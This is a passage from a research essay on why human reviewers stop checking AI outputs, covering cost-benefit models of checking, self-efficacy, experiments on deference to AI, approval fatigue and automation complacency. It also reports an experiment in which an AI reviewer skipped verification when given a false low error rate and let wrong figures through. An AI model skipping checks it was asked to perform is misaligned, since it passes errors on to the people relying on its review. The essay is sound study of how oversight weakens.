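Now suppose the AI improves until only one output in a hundred contains a serious error. The confident reviewer expects a check to save 0.01 × 0.6 × 400 = 2.4 minutes, less than the 5 minutes it takes, and stops checking. Even someone who was sure of catching every error would expect to save only 4 minutes. The confident reviewer now behaves like the one who had given up, although their self-efficacy hasn't changed, so we can't infer that reviewers have low self-efficacy just because they don't check.

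Deferring to the AI can also produce better answers. In an experiment described in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI's recommendations were 85% accurate. The treated group followed them 4.5 percentage points less often than the control group, and its performance was 2.7 points lower, a loss of 0.6 correct answers for each additional recommendation refused. By this rough calculation, the answers participants substituted were right only about 25% of the time.

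To defer reasonably, a reviewer needs some evidence about the error rate, p. At s = 0.6, checking is no longer worthwhile when the error rate falls below about 2.1%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies a standard statistical rule: to be 95% confident that an error rate is below x, someone must audit about 3/x outputs and find no errors. For 2.1%, that is roughly 140 clean audits. The audits must also be more thorough than the reviewer's usual checks, because a person who misses 40% of errors would record some faulty outputs as clean. A reviewer who stops checking after a good first week with the system does not have this evidence.

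### Ignored objections, wrong rejections and other people's losses

If objections may be ignored, the condition becomes p × s × r × L > c, where r is the chance the reviewer gives an objection of leading to any action. If the error rate is again 5% and the confident reviewer thinks that only 40% of objections lead to action, the expected saving falls from 12 minutes to 4.8. That is less than the time checking takes, so they stop. Bandura distinguishes between doubting oneself and expecting no response. This reviewer expects no response, so they need more authority, and training would not help.

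Checking can also lead a reviewer to reject a good output. Let f be the chance that they wrongly reject a good output after checking it, and k the cost of doing so. With r back at 1, checking pays when

p × s × L > c + (1 − p) × f × k

If a reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs (f = 0.1) and each wrong rejection wastes 40 minutes, false alarms add an average of 3.8 minutes to each check. The share of errors the reviewer must catch to make checking worthwhile (the threshold for s) then rises from 0.25 to 0.44. If f is 0.2, false alarms add 7.6 minutes, and even the reviewer who catches 60% of errors would save time by not checking. False alarms add this much time because good outputs outnumber bad ones by nineteen to one. A researcher who asks reviewers only whether they can spot errors therefore leaves out half of overseer self-efficacy, which is whether they can recognize a good output.

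The loss may also fall on someone else, such as a patient or a later user of the software. A reviewer who gives this loss a tenth of its full weight values a check at 1.2 minutes and skips it. Checking is worthwhile to the reviewer only if they give the loss at least 42% of its full weight. In Huang and colleagues' main numerical example, success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution, so the institution wants more checking than the worker will do.

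A better AI can therefore lead to more undetected errors. Suppose a reviewer gives the loss half its weight. When the AI's error rate is 5%, a check is worth 6 minutes to them, so they check and catch 60% of the errors, leaving errors in 2% of outputs. When the error rate falls to 3%, a check is worth only 3.6 minutes, so they stop checking and 3% of outputs go out with an error. Huang and colleagues likewise find that a more capable AI can make results worse for institutions whose workers are weak at verification.

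### How long to check

Reviewers decide how long to look as well as whether to look at all. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. In the symbols used above, the best checking time is

V = κ × ln(pL/κ)

or zero if pL is no greater than κ. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes and catching an error saves 590 minutes. Checking then pays only if the AI's error rate is above 0.85%, and at an error rate of 5% the best checking time is 8.9 minutes.

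Four predictions follow for human reviewers, all of them untested:

- Checking time falls with the logarithm of the AI's error rate. A tenfold improvement saves the same number of minutes whether the AI starts at 50% errors or at 10%, provided it still needs checking afterwards.
- If reviewers judge the error rate correctly, the share of all outputs that go out with an error stays the same, 0.85% in the example, however good the AI is, until it is good enough not to check. Up to that point, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate.
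- Making outputs easier to verify reduces both missed errors and total time.
- Reviewers who trust the AI too much work faster and miss more. If they think it errs ten times less often than it does, they appear to save about 12 minutes per task but lose 33.5 once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Distrusting it by the same factor costs only 7.

Lijo doesn't consider reviewers who misjudge how quickly they find errors, but the formula can accommodate them. Suppose the true κ is 5 minutes, the AI's error rate is 5%, and the reviewer chooses a checking time based on their estimate of κ. A higher estimate means lower self-efficacy.

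| Believed time to find an error | Time spent checking | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 66% |
| 5 minutes (correct) | 8.9 minutes | 83% |
| 10 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 89% |
| 20 minutes | 7.8 minutes | 79% |
| 30 minutes | none | 0% |

Reviewers who mildly doubt their ability to find errors spend longer checking and catch more of them, though the additional errors caught aren't worth the extra time. Those with severe doubts don't check at all. Under protection motivation theory, higher self-efficacy leads to more protective behavior, so the theory doesn't predict that mild doubts would increase checking.

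Research on other tasks gives the pattern some support. Vancouver, More and Yoder (2008), in *Self-efficacy and resource allocation*, manipulated self-efficacy among students playing a computer game and found that its relation to effort was discontinuous and changed direction. *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance* (2006) reports that, in an air traffic control task, higher self-efficacy went with worse performance within the same person over time. Bandura rejected findings of this kind and listed 20 deficiencies in Vancouver's studies, including poor measures of self-efficacy. In a reply hosted by Ohio University, Vancouver called 15 of the 20 points false or mostly false and the other five trivial. Confidence probably reduces effort in some settings, and assuming that reviewers are an exception would be unwise.

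Lijo tested two of the predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model received short financial briefs containing nine figures and could look up each figure in the original filing. The instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an undetected error as 600 minutes, so checking everything was better than checking nothing if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When the stated error rate was 2%, three in four reviews involved no lookups. At 10% and above, every review checked all nine figures. Almost no reviews checked only some of the figures, so the results resemble the simple threshold model more than the gradual one.

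Lijo then gave the model briefs of which 30% contained an error, but told it the rate was 3%. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. None survived when the model knew the true rate. Warning the model to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and still made no lookups. Whenever a lookup exposed the wrong figure, the model corrected it. False trust alone produced behavior that would look like giving up in a person. The experiment tested one model whose instructions stated the costs explicitly, so it isn't evidence about how people weigh them.

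### How to tell the explanations apart

Since several beliefs can stop a reviewer from checking, a researcher has to change one at a time and see whether checking resumes.

| Explanation | Change that should restore checking |
|---|---|
| Low self-efficacy | The reviewer comes to believe they can catch errors, and nothing else changes |
| Trust in the AI | The reviewer learns that the AI errs more often than they thought |
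| Fatigue | The reviewer takes a break, or sees the same item early in the session |
| Cost | The reviewer gets more time per item or quicker access to the evidence |
| Lack of authority | The reviewer learns that a rejection will block the output |

Some of these changes affect more than one belief. A button that opens the relevant source document reduces the effort of checking, but it also makes errors easier to find and so raises s. A researcher would have to ask reviewers about all the beliefs before and after the change. Paying reviewers more for each error they catch is a poor test, because it makes checking more attractive under almost any of the explanations.

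Comparing the AI's accuracy with the reviewer's also helps to distinguish trust from giving up. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* used one alarm system that was better than its participants at telling signals from noise and another that was worse. Relying on the better system may be sensible, but a person who knowingly follows the worse one has some reason other than its accuracy.

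Reviewers who lack time can behave much like reviewers who doubt their own ability. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that substantive review is possible only if reviewers have at least as much time as the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. A promotion seems unlikely to make examiners doubt themselves, so time pressure is the more plausible explanation.

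### An experiment that changes only the belief

To show that low self-efficacy itself stops people from checking, an experimenter has to raise or lower it at random while keeping skill, AI accuracy and the time and effort of checking the same. One possible method comes from another field. Cervone and Peake (1986) showed 62 students an apparently random high or low number before asking how well they would do on a problem-solving task. Those who saw the high number judged themselves more capable and then persisted longer. A second experiment with 23 high school students gave the same result. The number contained no information about the task, so skill is unlikely to explain the difference in persistence.

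A version for reviewers could go as follows:

1. Every participant receives the same training and learns that 5% of the AI's outputs contain an error.
2. Each draws what looks like a random number, either 3 or 17, and says whether they would catch more or fewer than that many errors out of 20. They then give their own estimate.
3. They also estimate the AI's error rate, the effort of a check and the chance that a rejection will count. If the draw has changed these beliefs too, the experiment has failed to isolate self-efficacy.
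4. They review a batch of outputs for the same pay. They may approve each output at once or open the evidence, which always takes the same time. Nobody learns their results until the end.
5. In a final batch, everyone must open the evidence. If the two groups then catch the same share of errors and reject the same share of good outputs, their skill was the same, and any earlier difference came from effort.

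The experimenter could also vary the error rate, p. With the times used above, neither a reviewer who believes s = 0.2 nor one who believes s = 0.6 should check when p is 0.01. When p is 0.05, only the second should check. When p is 0.20, both should, because even the doubtful reviewer expects to save 16 minutes. If doubtful reviewers still didn't check at 0.20, the calculation would explain their behavior poorly, and Bandura's idea that people with serious doubts simply give up would seem more plausible.

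No published study appears to have run this experiment on people reviewing AI outputs, though several come close. Spitzer and Holstein randomly assigned information about the data and the AI, but only measured participants' efficacy beliefs. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, randomly told people that an AI's stock predictions were 51% or 80% accurate. They estimated that shaping people's confidence could improve joint performance by nearly 50%, but they did not change anyone's confidence. The estimate compares decisions that people happened to make with high or low confidence, which may differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

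Other studies did change people's confidence, but probably changed something else too. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), randomly assigned AI advice raised people's confidence in themselves, and those who relied on the advice more also gained confidence in the AI. The experiment in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) showed people the AI's own confidence, which may change how they view the AI as well as themselves. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) is about bringing people's confidence into line with their accuracy. Spitzer and Holstein describe its method as showing people how their past confidence compared with their results. This feedback is useful in practice, but it may also teach people which cases they get wrong.

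### Where the comparison with security fails

Most security studies ask people about threats to their own accounts or their employer's, but reviewers often protect strangers. Lowering the weight of L in the model accounts for this. However, a reviewer who cares little about the loss then looks the same as one who expects others to ignore objections, because both factors multiply the same product. An experimenter could separate them by randomly assigning the loss from a missed error to the reviewer or someone else, while guaranteeing that every rejection takes effect.

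Unlike Witte's extended parallel process model, the checking model does not include fear. Lijo's AI reviewers stopped checking after comparing the costs in their instructions, so fear is not necessary to explain why a reviewer stops. The two models also make opposite predictions about some people. If the loss rises from 400 minutes to 800, a check becomes worth 8 minutes to the reviewer who believes s = 0.2, so the checking model predicts that they will start checking. Witte's model predicts that a large enough threat will make a person with low efficacy avoid the problem more. If higher stakes never reduce checking, there is little reason to include fear control in an account of routine review.

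Feedback is rare in both fields, but in review the available feedback can also mislead. Naito points out that institutions see only the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors. If reviewers go from catching 60% of them to catching 20%, the number of reported errors falls from 30 to 10, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the AI. Reviewers who made that mistake would lower their estimate of p and check even less, which would reduce the number of reported errors further.

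## Whether reviewers who doubt their own judgment defer to the AI

If self-doubt makes reviewers give up, people who doubt their judgment should check AI outputs less and adopt them more often. Bandura's idea of proxy control leads to the same prediction, and surveys of people who use AI at work offer some support. Experiments complicate the prediction because people who adopt an AI's answers often feel more capable afterward.

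### What workers say about their own checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three real tasks, such as preparing a leaflet for diabetic patients or writing code for a web application, which left 936 usable examples. For each one, they rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate its output. This last rating is nearly the same thing as overseer self-efficacy. Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples.

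Lee and colleagues then estimated how each rating related to the odds of a "yes", meaning the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no". In their model, each extra point of confidence multiplies the odds by e^b, where b is the rating's coefficient. The last column below shows this effect for a person who would otherwise have a 60% chance of answering yes.

| Confidence in | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | New chance of "yes" |
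|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | 0.50 | 43% |
| One's own ability to do the task | 0.26 | 1.30 | 66% |
| One's own ability to evaluate the output | 0.31 | 1.36 | 67% |

People who felt able to judge the output reported more critical thinking, as the theory predicts. But people's confidence in the AI mattered about twice as much, and the evidence for it is much firmer. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was below 0.001 for confidence in the AI and 0.046 for confidence in evaluating the output, just under the usual limit of 0.05. General trust in generative AI made no difference once the model included these ratings, so what mattered was how good people thought the AI was at the specific task.

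The survey gives less support to Bandura's claim about effort. Participants rated whether six kinds of thinking took more or less effort with AI than without it. Confidence in evaluating the output was not significantly related to effort in any of the six, including quality checking. Participants who were more confident in doing the task reported slightly more effort in quality checking, with each step up in confidence associated with a 0.10-point increase on an effort scale from −2 to 2. These ratings compare work with AI to work without it, so they are a poor measure of how hard anyone checked a particular output.

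Participants also explained in their own words what kept them from thinking critically. Lee and colleagues sorted the answers into barriers of awareness, motivation and ability:

- Awareness: 83 participants said they trusted or relied on the AI for the task, and 55 considered the task trivial.
- Motivation: 44 lacked time, among them a sales representative with a daily quota, and 11 thought that checking was somebody else's job.
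- Ability: 58 had trouble inspecting the AI's answers, for instance because they didn't know the subject, and 72 had trouble improving an answer even when they could see what was wrong with it.

These are counts of people who happened to mention a barrier, so they don't measure how common each barrier is. The people who couldn't improve a faulty answer had enough self-efficacy to find a problem but not to fix it.

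A few participants said they accepted the AI's version by default because they didn't think they could check grammar or write a legal letter by themselves. Lee and colleagues discuss these people under awareness, next to those who trusted the AI, and do not count them separately, so the survey doesn't show how often self-doubt alone was the obstacle. The grouping makes some sense, because a person who thinks "it writes better English than I do" holds a belief about the AI as well as about themselves. Many of the 58 who had trouble inspecting answers may have been right that they lacked the knowledge to do so.

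### A survey that found no direct link

Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, put the same three confidence questions to 891 college students, 645 in the United States and 246 in Türkiye. Confidence did not directly predict critical thinking (coefficient 0.056, p = 0.336), but it had a small indirect effect (0.029). More confident students were more practiced with AI, more practiced students divided the work with it more deliberately and reworked its output more, and students who did those things were more likely to report thinking critically.

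This result doesn't necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues', because the two surveys measured different things. The students rated their confidence in general, not for a particular task, and their three answers were correlated closely enough that Akgun and Toker combined them into one score. In the survey of workers, confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself had opposite effects. The coefficients for the workers' three ratings add up to −0.12, so a one-point rise in all three would hardly change the odds. A combined score would therefore show almost no effect even if each kind of confidence mattered a good deal.

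The outcome measure was also coarse. Akgun and Toker asked whether students had "ever" thought reflectively or critically while working on an academic task with AI. A student who once looked up a date and a student who checks every reference would both say yes. The researchers dropped 26 respondents who could not name anything they had done to support their answers, but this yes-or-no question still can't detect someone who gradually checks less, which is what disengagement would look like.

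Students who said that the AI's draft shaped the direction of their work also tended to say that they had reworked the draft and considered alternatives (a correlation of 0.49). People who use AI heavily may both be influenced by it and scrutinize it, so researchers can't infer how much people scrutinize AI output from a measure of deference alone.

Like most of the security studies, both of these surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether feeling capable leads people to check or checking makes them feel capable. Akgun and Toker placed confidence before experience in their model for theoretical reasons, and their data can't confirm that order. Expertise could also produce the link, and neither survey tested anyone's skill. An experienced nurse, for example, is both more confident about a medical leaflet and more likely to notice something wrong in it.

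It is also unclear what people mean when they say they thought critically. In Lee and colleagues' survey, the term included setting a goal and rewording a prompt, neither of which would catch an error. But most of the activities participants described involved inspecting the answer. For example, 125 compared it with definite criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 looked for confirmation in outside sources. Lee and colleagues add that participants sometimes confused less effort with less critical thinking, especially when they were pleased with the result.

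Self-reports of checking can be informative. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a 13-item questionnaire over six studies with 1,341 people. It covers how far people verify what an AI tells them, how motivated they are to learn how the models work and fail, and how much they reflect on the consequences of relying on them. In the last study, where participants checked facts with the help of a chatbot, those with higher scores used more ways of verifying, used them more often, and were better at telling true claims from false ones. The questionnaire measures an inclination to check, and a person could have that inclination without thinking they are good at checking. A researcher could give reviewers both this questionnaire and a measure of self-efficacy to see whether some score high on one and low on the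 other.

### Handing over the cases one feels unsure of

In Spitzer and Holstein's experiment, 240 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, given their age, education, occupation and working hours. Each participant saw 12 cases and either decided each one themselves or delegated it to an AI that was right 77% of the time in testing. Before the task, they rated their own ability and the AI's in general. Then, before each decision to keep or delegate a case, they rated from 0 to 100% how well suited they and the AI were to solve it. Collecting these ratings first removes some of the doubt about whether participants' confidence in themselves came before their decisions or after.

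Spitzer and Holstein used the differences between the case ratings and the general ones to explain who delegated what:

P(delegate) = σ(β₀ + β_S × ΔS + β_A × ΔA)

ΔS is the participant's rating of themselves on this case minus their general self-efficacy, ΔA is the same difference for the AI, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Among participants who received no extra information, β_S was −3.07 and β_A was 1.12. For someone equally likely to keep or delegate a case, feeling 20 points less capable on it raises the predicted probability of delegating to about 65%, while thinking the AI 20 points more capable raises it only to about 56%. Self-doubt about a case was the stronger influence here, the reverse of the pattern among Lee and colleagues' workers.

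However, the equation compares each participant with their own usual level. A participant who feels hopeless at every case has a ΔS of zero throughout, as does one who feels expert at every case. The result therefore shows that people hand over the cases they feel less confident about than usual, but not that people with low self-efficacy overall hand over more.

The person and the AI together did slightly worse on cases where participants felt more capable than usual (a coefficient of −0.36). So if participants made a mistake, it was keeping those cases, not handing over the ones they doubted. Information about the data or the AI's accuracy made participants act more strongly on how capable they felt, but did not improve the results.

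Spitzer and Holstein also report that participants rated the AI higher on individual cases than in general, which they call AI optimism. Participants without extra information rated it at 74.7% on individual cases and 64.9% in general, a gap of about 10 points. Among those who had seen only how accurate the AI was for different kinds of people, the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer significant. The name is a little misleading, since the ratings on individual cases were closer to the AI's actual accuracy of 77%. Participants rated individual cases with a slider but gave their general belief by agreeing or disagreeing with three statements, and this difference in questions and scales may account for part of the gap.

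The main limitation of this experiment for understanding reviewers is that participants never saw the AI's answers, so they could not check or reject them. Once they delegated a case, they had no influence over it. A reviewer sees the output, which may help them recognize a bad answer but can also sway someone who would have done well alone.

### Deferring and feeling more confident

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) showed people an AI's answers and controlled whether those answers were right. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants solved seven puzzles of a type where a wrong answer comes to mind immediately. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

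In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built into the page. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These averages include nearly half of the puzzles on which participants could have used the chatbot but never opened it. When they did consult it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

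Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure overstates how fully participants surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answer was the intuitive one, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many participants would have given a wrong answer without the chatbot. Others may have checked the chatbot's reasoning but missed the flaw. The 14-point drop, which is still large, is a better measure of the harm the wrong answers did.

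Participants who had the chatbot were also more confident. At the end, they rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so its users solved only about 51% of the puzzles. That was roughly 5 points more than people working alone, but their confidence was 12 points higher. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In a later experiment that asked about each answer separately, participants were equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

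These findings seem to conflict with the idea that people defer because they feel outmatched. If that were so, the people who relied on the chatbot should have felt less sure of themselves. The idea could still be right, for two reasons. First, participants rated their confidence in the answers they submitted, and a person who doubts their own reasoning can be quite sure of an answer they copied from a source they trust. Second, they gave the ratings afterwards, so someone might have started out in doubt, deferred to the chatbot and ended up reassured. Shaw and Nave mention people's belief in their own reasoning as a likely influence on surrender, but they did not test it.

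The experiments did measure trust in AI. In the first, each standard deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers in that experiment. In the second, trust still predicted who followed the chatbot, but test scores did not. As in the survey of workers, people's belief about the AI was the most consistent predictor.

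An experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* measured confidence in oneself and in the AI separately, and it suggests that confidence drawn from the AI becomes self-confidence. The people who gained self-confidence from randomly assigned advice often stayed close to the AI's text. A quarter of their plans were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 1% of the plans from people who received no advice. Relying more on the advice was associated with larger gains, regardless of how confident people had been beforehand. In an earlier experiment, participants could choose whether to see the advice, and those who declined it gained the most self-confidence. People who decline advice probably differ from those who take it, so the experiment with random assignment is the better guide to the advice's effect.

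*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgment moved toward the confidence that the AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident after they stopped working with it. Immediate feedback on their answers weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

Surveying reviewers only once, after they have worked with the AI for months, can hide the effect of self-doubt on deference. A reviewer might doubt their judgment in the first week, begin to accept the AI's verdicts, and later feel competent because the verdicts they approve sound right. A survey in the sixth month would record high self-efficacy and little scrutiny. If many reviewers had the same history, the survey would find no link between self-doubt and deference, or even a reversed one, although the deference began with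 doubt. To test whether doubt leads to deference, researchers would need to ask reviewers how capable they feel before the AI shows them anything, and then follow them over time.

### What rewards and feedback changed

Shaw and Nave's other experiments tested two rival explanations for deference, lack of time and lack of motivation. In one, 228 of 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles than participants without the limit, but they consulted the chatbot no more often (on 50% of puzzles, against 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%). The tasks were short and done in a single session, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers with hundreds of items in a queue.

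In the other experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% among participants without rewards or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The shares of puzzles solved were as follows:

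| Situation | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The rise in rejections means that much of the deference in the group without rewards and feedback was not due to an inability to catch the chatbot's errors. But participants with rewards and feedback were also much better at solving puzzles alone. Compared with working alone, having a wrong chatbot available lowered scores by about 12 points without rewards and feedback, and by about 19 points with them. The scores for working alone come from one puzzle per participant, so the difference between 12 and 19 may not mean much. Still, there is no sign that rewards and feedback made participants immune, since they followed a wrong answer most of the time once they had asked the chatbot for it.

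The experiment can't show whether self-efficacy caused the improvement, because the same participants received both the money and the feedback, and their possible effects can't be separated. Money raises the value of getting an answer right, so in the simple model of checking it could push someone over the threshold without changing their self-efficacy. The feedback showed participants that the chatbot was often wrong, which lowers AI efficacy. It also showed them when their own reasoning had worked, and Bandura considered that kind of success the strongest source of self-efficacy.

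### Teachers who had little reason for doubt

Professionals also defer on tasks that should be well within their ability. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers, averaging about 20 years of experience, to review the grade on one piece of student work. Each teacher saw an exercise with five answers, a list of which were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Goulas and colleagues told a random half of the teachers that another teacher had given the grade and the rest that an AI system had. They measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

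When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade if they believed a colleague had set the harsh one, and 1.59 points, or 14% further, if they believed an AI had. After adjusting for differences among the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. The label therefore added modestly to an error that was already substantial when teachers believed the grade came from a colleague. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

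Public accounts of the experiment go further than the paper. The headline of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* contradicts the teachers' ratings, which were lower for the AI grader than for the human one on every quality the researchers asked about, including ability and fairness. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the AI label "substantially reduced the likelihood of correction". The paper's summary uses similar language, but the experiment's main measure was the average distance from the fair grade, which doesn't show how many teachers left the grade unchanged.

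It is unclear why the teachers deferred more to the AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceptions of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the effect, and suggest that strictness makes an AI seem competent. But teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when it was strict, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so they may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit that choice. The researchers describe this part of the evidence as suggestive.

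Self-doubt also seems unlikely to explain the effect of the AI label. Teachers had the list in front of them and only had to count the correct answers and give two points for each, so few can have doubted that they could do it. The label had its clearest effect among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or rated their own technological literacy highly. Among teachers with lower technological literacy, the effect was small and not significant. Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between such groups are uncertain, and being comfortable with technology is not the same as being confident about grading. But if the pattern holds, the reviewers who defer most will include people who are comfortable with AI, and a program that looks for reviewers who doubt themselves would miss them.

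The experiment is a limited model of review work. Teachers graded one exercise in return for a €0.50 donation to charity, and no student would see the result. Real grading is also more ambiguous, which might make teachers rely more on the AI or trust their professional judgment more.

### When doubt leads to more checking

There is little direct evidence on whether reviewers who doubt their own judgment defer to the AI. Spitzer and Holstein showed that people hand over cases on which they feel less capable than usual, and Lee and colleagues found a weak link between feeling able to evaluate outputs and reporting critical thought. People deferred in Shaw and Nave's experiments and in the teachers' experiment, but nobody had asked them beforehand whether they thought they could judge the answers. There are also reasons to think doubt sometimes makes people defer less.

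*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) analyzes interviews and comments in which 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's answers and 51% said they do so selectively. When participants did not verify, it was usually because they lacked knowledge of the subject, which fits the theory. But one participant said that the less they could check an answer from their own knowledge, the more likely they were to verify it.

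The two statements are compatible if judging an answer from memory and looking it up are separate abilities. Someone who knows nothing about tax law has good reason to look up an answer if they know how to find the relevant page on a government website, but not if they couldn't make sense of the page. A questionnaire for reviewers should therefore ask whether they can find and use evidence, as well as whether they know the subject. A developer who can't read a shell script may still be able to run it somewhere harmless or show it to a colleague, and their belief about those options should determine whether they try.

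These figures are self-reports, though, and a record of what people actually did is a better guide.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), researchers varied how a language model expressed its uncertainty and logged whether participants followed the model's links or searched the internet themselves before answering each question. They also asked participants which sources they had used, to compare their answers with the logs.

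Researchers can use logs of this kind to distinguish someone who accepts an answer after opening the source from someone who rubber-stamps it. Shaw and Nave's measures would treat the two alike. But logs don't capture checking that people do in their heads, so an expert who already knows the answer and clicks on nothing may look as careless as someone who has given up. To interpret the clicks, a researcher would need to know who could judge the answer unaided and who believed they could. The experiment varied the model's stated certainty but did not manipulate participants' beliefs about themselves, so it is more useful as a template for measuring scrutiny than as a test of self-doubt.

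People who doubt their expertise also respond to signs that the AI has limits. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that sometimes declined to give advice. The abstentions made people with low perceived expertise less willing to accept the advice the AI did give, and made people who saw themselves as experts more willing. They did not change how confident participants were in their own initial answers, so a shift in self-confidence is unlikely to be the cause. Perceived expertise probably correlates with real knowledge, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. Still, self-doubt doesn't seem to simply make people defer, since the participants who doubted their expertise became more selective when the AI declined some questions.

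## How scrutiny declines over repeated approvals

The experiments on deference asked people for a few decisions in one sitting, but a developer who works with a coding agent may answer hundreds of prompts in a day. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, answering so many prompts leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Like "security fatigue", the term covers more than tiredness. Research on monitoring work has found that people are also worse at detecting errors when automation is reliable and when errors are rare, and taking a break would not obviously help in either case.

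### Watching for a long time

Vigilance research began in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. People in his experiments watched for brief, occasional signals and detected fewer after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Since a phone call isn't rest, exhaustion probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

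Psychologists still disagree about what changes in the person watching. Many of them use signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two kinds of item apart from how readily they report one of them. For a reviewer, let H be the share of bad outputs they reject and F the share of good outputs they reject by mistake. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: t = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

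Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is 1 and z(16%) is −1. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling good outputs from bad ones. A higher t means they want stronger evidence before rejecting an output. The table shows how an invented reviewer's results could change over a long session.

| Reviewer | Bad outputs rejected | Good outputs rejected | d′ | t |
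|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Wants stronger evidence before rejecting | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Is worse at telling good from bad | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Approves half of the outputs without looking | 42% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Early experiments gave conflicting evidence about which of these changes occurs. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report doubtful signals, whereas Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Jerison and Pickett suggested a third possibility, that people sometimes decide not to look. Klein and Feltmate point out that not looking is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. In the last row of the table, for example, the reviewer judges as well as ever when they look, but both numbers have changed.

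A reviewer who doubts their own judgment might read everything but hesitate to reject, or might stop reading. Counting missed errors can't distinguish between these behaviors, so a study of giving up also needs to record wrong rejections and whether reviewers opened the evidence.

An approval prompt also stays on the screen until someone answers it, whereas Mackworth's signals vanished within moments. A developer therefore can't miss the prompt itself but can still overlook what is in it.

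### Supervising reliable automation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

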